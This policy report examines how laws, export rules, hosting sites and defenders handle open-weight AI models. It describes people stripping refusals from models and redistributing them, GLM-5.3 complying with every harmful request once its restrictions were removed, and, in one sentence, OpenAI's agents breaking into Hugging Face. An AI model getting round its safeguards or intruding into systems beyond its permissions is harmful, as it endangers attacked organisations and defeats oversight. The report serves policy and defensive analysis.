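The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with *systemic risk*. A model counts as one of these if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add others. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply.

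California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks and securing their models' weights, and follow it. New York's RAISE Act is now similar, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. The table also includes an American export rule that the government soon withdrew and a Chinese rule that has only been proposed.

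| Rule | What it covers | Duty concerning weights | Effect on publishing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, since August 2025 | Models above 10²⁵ calculations, and others the Commission adds | Adequate security for the model and the machines that hold it | Allowed, but the developer must still assess and reduce the risks |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ calculations; full duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | A public plan for securing unreleased weights | Allowed |
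| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's | Allowed |
| US export rule, January to May 2025 | Closed models of at least 10²⁶ calculations | A licence to send weights to most countries | Not covered |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Large or leading models | A licence to export weights that are not yet public | Unclear; open-source work may get automatic licences |

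The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, goes into more detail about security. Developers who sign it must protect weights against insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, roughly the groups that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. The Code reasonably exempts models less capable than one anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing them. But if open-weight models stay only a few months behind closed ones, the duty to guard any particular closed model may not last long.

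Özcan and colleagues note that the Code's drafters recognised that models are hard to monitor after publication. The drafters encouraged developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release and on warning people who build on their models.

People who remove a model's refusals mostly escape these duties. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

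Under California's reporting rule, unauthorised access to weights counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer that loses a model to a foreign intelligence agency may not have to report it. A duty to report every known theft would give governments a better record, though it wouldn't cover thefts that the developer never noticed.

The thresholds largely determine which foreign models these laws cover. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that, as of 20 October 2026, the most heavily trained Chinese models had used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in training. That is above the EU's threshold but a fifth of California's. If the estimate is right, SB 53 covered none of the Chinese open-weight models then available.

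A fixed threshold also becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve. For example, GPT-4 was above the EU's threshold, while the more capable DeepSeek V3 was well below it.

### American controls on exporting models

The US export rule of January 2025 would have required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of their most advanced closed models to most countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule, days before companies had to comply. Such a rule can influence where a company keeps its weights, but it doesn't stop a thief from sending stolen copies abroad.

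In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using the models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, and the restrictions were later lifted. A government can make this kind of request only while the developer controls access. If Anthropic had published the weights, it would have had no way to keep foreign nationals from using them.

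### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The ministries allowed a month for comments, and Ding and Anderson still described it as a proposal in a November report for Bloomberg. But exporters had to start registering any export of the listed technologies immediately, and ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list.

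The export bans cover only some AI technology. KSL reports that they apply to the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, as well as AI agents designed for settings such as national defence. According to Ding and Anderson, China also plans to ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

Leading general-purpose models would need a licence instead. On ChinaTalk's reading of the draft, a model would need one if it met any of three conditions:

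- Training it took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the rule for large models as covering those trained on "important data", so the rule's exact scope is uncertain.

ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model that met the first condition and only four that met the second, including Kimi K3. A developer could avoid the second condition by keeping a model just under 2 trillion weights, although Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion. The third condition is the vaguest, because a model could qualify through its overall performance, safety or usage, and the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

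It is also unclear how far the rules would stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson as saying that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Open-source development could qualify for automatic licences, so a company might only have to register a large new model before publishing it. ChinaTalk points out that the public-domain exemption also gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

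ChinaTalk thinks the government's rules for leading models are mainly meant to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property, while its rules for hacking tools are mainly about state security. If so, officials deciding which exports to allow may be more concerned about valuable models than dangerous ones.

### Are Chinese developers holding back?

Some Chinese developers have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai ran security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

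These decisions are evidence against the assumption that Chinese developers will publish whatever they can build, however careful American companies are. They are weaker evidence that the developers held back for safety. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, cited safety, warning that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become good enough to do real harm. But Alibaba may earn more from a model that customers can use only through its service, and some of the changes came after the government proposed its export rules. Companies that hold back because of government pressure might stop doing so if the policy changes.

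The measures also differ in how well they survive tampering. If Tencent and Moonshot left knowledge about hacking out of their models' training, removing the models' refusals won't add it. Stokel-Walker found someone on Hugging Face advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That version might answer requests for help with an attack, but not very well.

Ding and Anderson cite no test of how much ability either model lost. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material from training data was a good compromise but "not perfect". Casper and colleagues think it is still unclear whether such filtering can work for hacking.

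Z.ai's reviews and warnings may have helped the organisations it contacted, but they didn't make GLM-5.3 harmless. In September Anthropic found that the model built working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Stokel-Walker reports that in separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request when it ran without its safety restrictions.

### What a hosting site can remove

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It also requires users to reduce the risk that their uploads help someone produce child abuse or pro-terror material. The company can remove files and close accounts, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

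The rule on hacking depends on a model's intended purpose, which is hard to judge when someone has only removed its refusals. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker advertised for offensive hacking. It left up the same person's other version of GLM-5.3 with refusals removed, along with several models that other people advertised for attacks. The makers of one of those models claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one model and left the others.

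If a site removes models mainly because of what uploaders write about them, an uploader can avoid removal by posting the same file with a different description. Testing the models would be more reliable, but much more expensive for a site with thousands of them.

Hugging Face does not always close users' accounts when it removes their models. Transformer found in June 2026 that most of the users it had identified in an earlier investigation of tools for sexual deepfakes still seemed to have accounts, although some or all of their content was gone. Reporting a repository opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. This lets others scrutinise the complaint, but it may deter some people whose likeness appears in a sexual image model from reporting it.

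Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, which are applications that people use on its site. If Hugging Face removes one, people can no longer use it there, although they may have copied the code or the model. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics examined the most popular Spaces and set up some of its own to see what people asked for. It found that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual, and that 83% of these were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of moderation.

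Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face in July, citing an AI Forensics finding that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily undressed a photograph of a clothed woman (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Hugging Face can't recall downloaded models, but that doesn't explain why it left these tools running on its own site.

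### Why redistributors are an easier target

A few accounts repackage most of the models that have been stripped of their refusals, so a hosting site can remove more copies by acting against those accounts than by pursuing the people who removed the refusals. 10a Labs found that 22 producers had made 31% of the original stripped models, or about 1,080 repositories, while the three largest redistributors had posted about 4,200 repositories. The repackaged versions also matter more to ordinary users, because few people can run a large model until someone has made it smaller.

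Closing these accounts would also remove unrelated models. By 10a Labs' count, 80% of the largest redistributor's models are refusal-stripped, which implies that the account has posted about 700 others. The third-largest account mostly converts ordinary models. 10a Labs puts its refusal-stripped share at 6%, but the totals it reports, 364 out of more than 26,000, work out to about 1.4%.

Hugging Face could remove individual files and leave the accounts open. That would keep ordinary models available but still affect people who have lawful uses for models that have had their refusals removed, such as testing a company's security. It could also keep the files but leave them out of search results, or require users to identify themselves before downloading. Either measure would probably deter casual users more than determined criminals.

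Services that install models on people's computers could also help. One such service offers a family of refusal-stripped models by default, and 30% of the applications 10a Labs found use that family. The service could influence many new projects by changing its default. Messaging companies have some control too, because 110 of the applications connect to Telegram, where people without technical skills can use a refusal-stripped model through a chat. Telegram could block such a chat account, but the account's operator would still have the model.

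### Chips and rented machines

American export controls keep the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. They work best against anyone trying to train a leading model, because that takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Buying that many in secret is hard, and smuggled chips still need a building, electricity and engineers. Companies can get around the controls by renting chips in another country, so governments enforcing them have to watch data centres abroad as well as shipments.

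Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. By the earlier estimate, a thousand agents using a trillion-weight model would need about 256 data-centre chips. Smugglers could get enough by diverting 0.1% of a shipment of 300,000 chips. Export controls can therefore slow a rival developer without stopping a criminal group from using models that other developers publish. They have even less effect on small models that run on laptops.

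Companies that rent out computing power are better placed to stop criminals. They can check who their customers are and investigate when a small business suddenly orders dozens of graphics processors, which may mean an intruder has hijacked its account. They can also decline to offer a public service running a model that has been modified to stop refusing harmful requests. But a company that rents out a bare machine usually can't see what the customer runs on it without inspecting private data, and lawful customers would have good reason to object.

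Checks on customers would make crime more expensive, especially for groups that need many machines for weeks, even though a criminal can go to a less careful company.

### The dispute over restricting open weights

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that published weights make advanced AI available to more people and let outsiders find and fix flaws. CBS News reports that they also argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

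Anthropic did not sign. A few days later Amodei wrote that he disagreed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, and that the opposite seemed at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests in the question. NVIDIA sells chips used to run open-weight models and has bought Hugging Face, while Anthropic competes with those models.

Researchers' experience partly supports the companies' argument. Many of the experiments on removing refusals, and on making them harder to remove, required access to weights. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the leading ones. The evidence of economic benefits is less direct. Özcan and colleagues had to infer them from related fields, citing a 2024 study's projection that open-source software would contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run.

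Hugging Face's response to a break-in by OpenAI's agents illustrates why defenders want open weights. Leading closed models blocked the company's investigation, so it used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). If the US government had banned American companies from using Chinese models, Hugging Face would have lost that option, but a criminal could have ignored the ban.

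The case is weaker evidence against a limit that applies only to the most capable models. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the leading closed models overall, so a high enough threshold might not have affected it. The closed models' developers could also have given Hugging Face a version with fewer restrictions. This would help during an attack only if access were arranged beforehand or approved within hours.

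Özcan and colleagues propose judging each release by its risk. Developers would publish a highly capable model's weights only if there was credible evidence that they could manage the dangers. Most open-weight models would be unaffected. Even among the ten most downloaded language models in July 2025, some were about 400 times the size of others, so one rule for all of them would make little sense.

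Developers could also offer a model through a service first, an approach that Casper and colleagues discuss. That would give defenders time with the model before attackers can run it privately.

A limit of this kind needs a good test. Computing power and size are easy to measure but don't show what a model can do, so testers would have to measure its dangerous abilities directly, with its safeguards removed. They would then have to judge its marginal risk, and would probably disagree about borderline cases.

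Licence terms are a poor substitute for withholding the weights. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence explicitly forbade it.

A limit in one country would at least delay the first release if that country's developers were ahead, even if equally capable models later came out in other countries. The recent decisions in China suggest that developers elsewhere might also hold back. The case for a limit is strongest for models that could substantially help someone cause an epidemic, since one misuse could be catastrophic. It is weaker for hacking, because a limit would also deprive defenders of useful tools and they can often repair the damage. A general ban on open-weight models would give up many of their benefits to prevent harms that most of these models can't cause.

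### Preparing for copies that nobody can recall

Preparation can work against any unsafe copy, whether somebody stole the model, downloaded it or trained it from scratch. In computer security, the most urgent task is to install fixes faster, because capable models can now use a published fix to develop an attack.

A made-up example shows how much speed matters. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines install a fix every ten days. If attackers need 30 days to build an attack, 12.5% of the machines are still vulnerable when it is ready. If a model lets attackers build it in three days, 81% are still vulnerable. If defenders also speed up, so that half of the remaining machines install the fix every two days, 35% are still vulnerable. That is worse than the original 12.5% because defenders became five times as fast while attackers became ten times as fast.

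Makers of phones and browsers can install many updates automatically. Hospitals and factories often have to test an update first, or can't install one because the manufacturer has stopped supporting the equipment. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most digital products to provide security updates, usually for at least five years, but its main duties don't apply until December 2027. Medical devices have separate rules. Disconnecting old equipment from the internet may be more practical than waiting for a fix.

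Defenders can find more flaws before attackers do if they get early access to a capable model, as some did with Claude Mythos Preview. Developers of open-weight models can give defenders a similar head start by warning the makers of vulnerable software before publishing the weights, as Z.ai says it did. The warning helps only if the software makers have time to respond, so a developer could wait to publish until fixes exist for the most serious flaws.

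Small organisations are the hardest to help. A local hospital may have nobody who can use an advanced model or act on a list of flaws. Giving large software companies early access to these models helps the hospital only once the companies' fixes reach its machines. Governments could pay for shared security teams, which would probably help the hospital more than an account with an AI company.

Preventing biological attacks requires controls on materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening works equally well whether the customer got advice from an unsafe copy or a textbook. It misses customers of companies that don't screen, and laboratories that can make DNA on their own machines. A law requiring every seller to screen, including those who sell the machines,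 would leave fewer gaps.

Screening can offset some of the help a model gives without stopping everyone. In Olvera's seven-step example, a model that made the planning step certain to succeed would double the overall chance of success. If screening then halved the chance of getting the materials, the overall chance would return to its original level.
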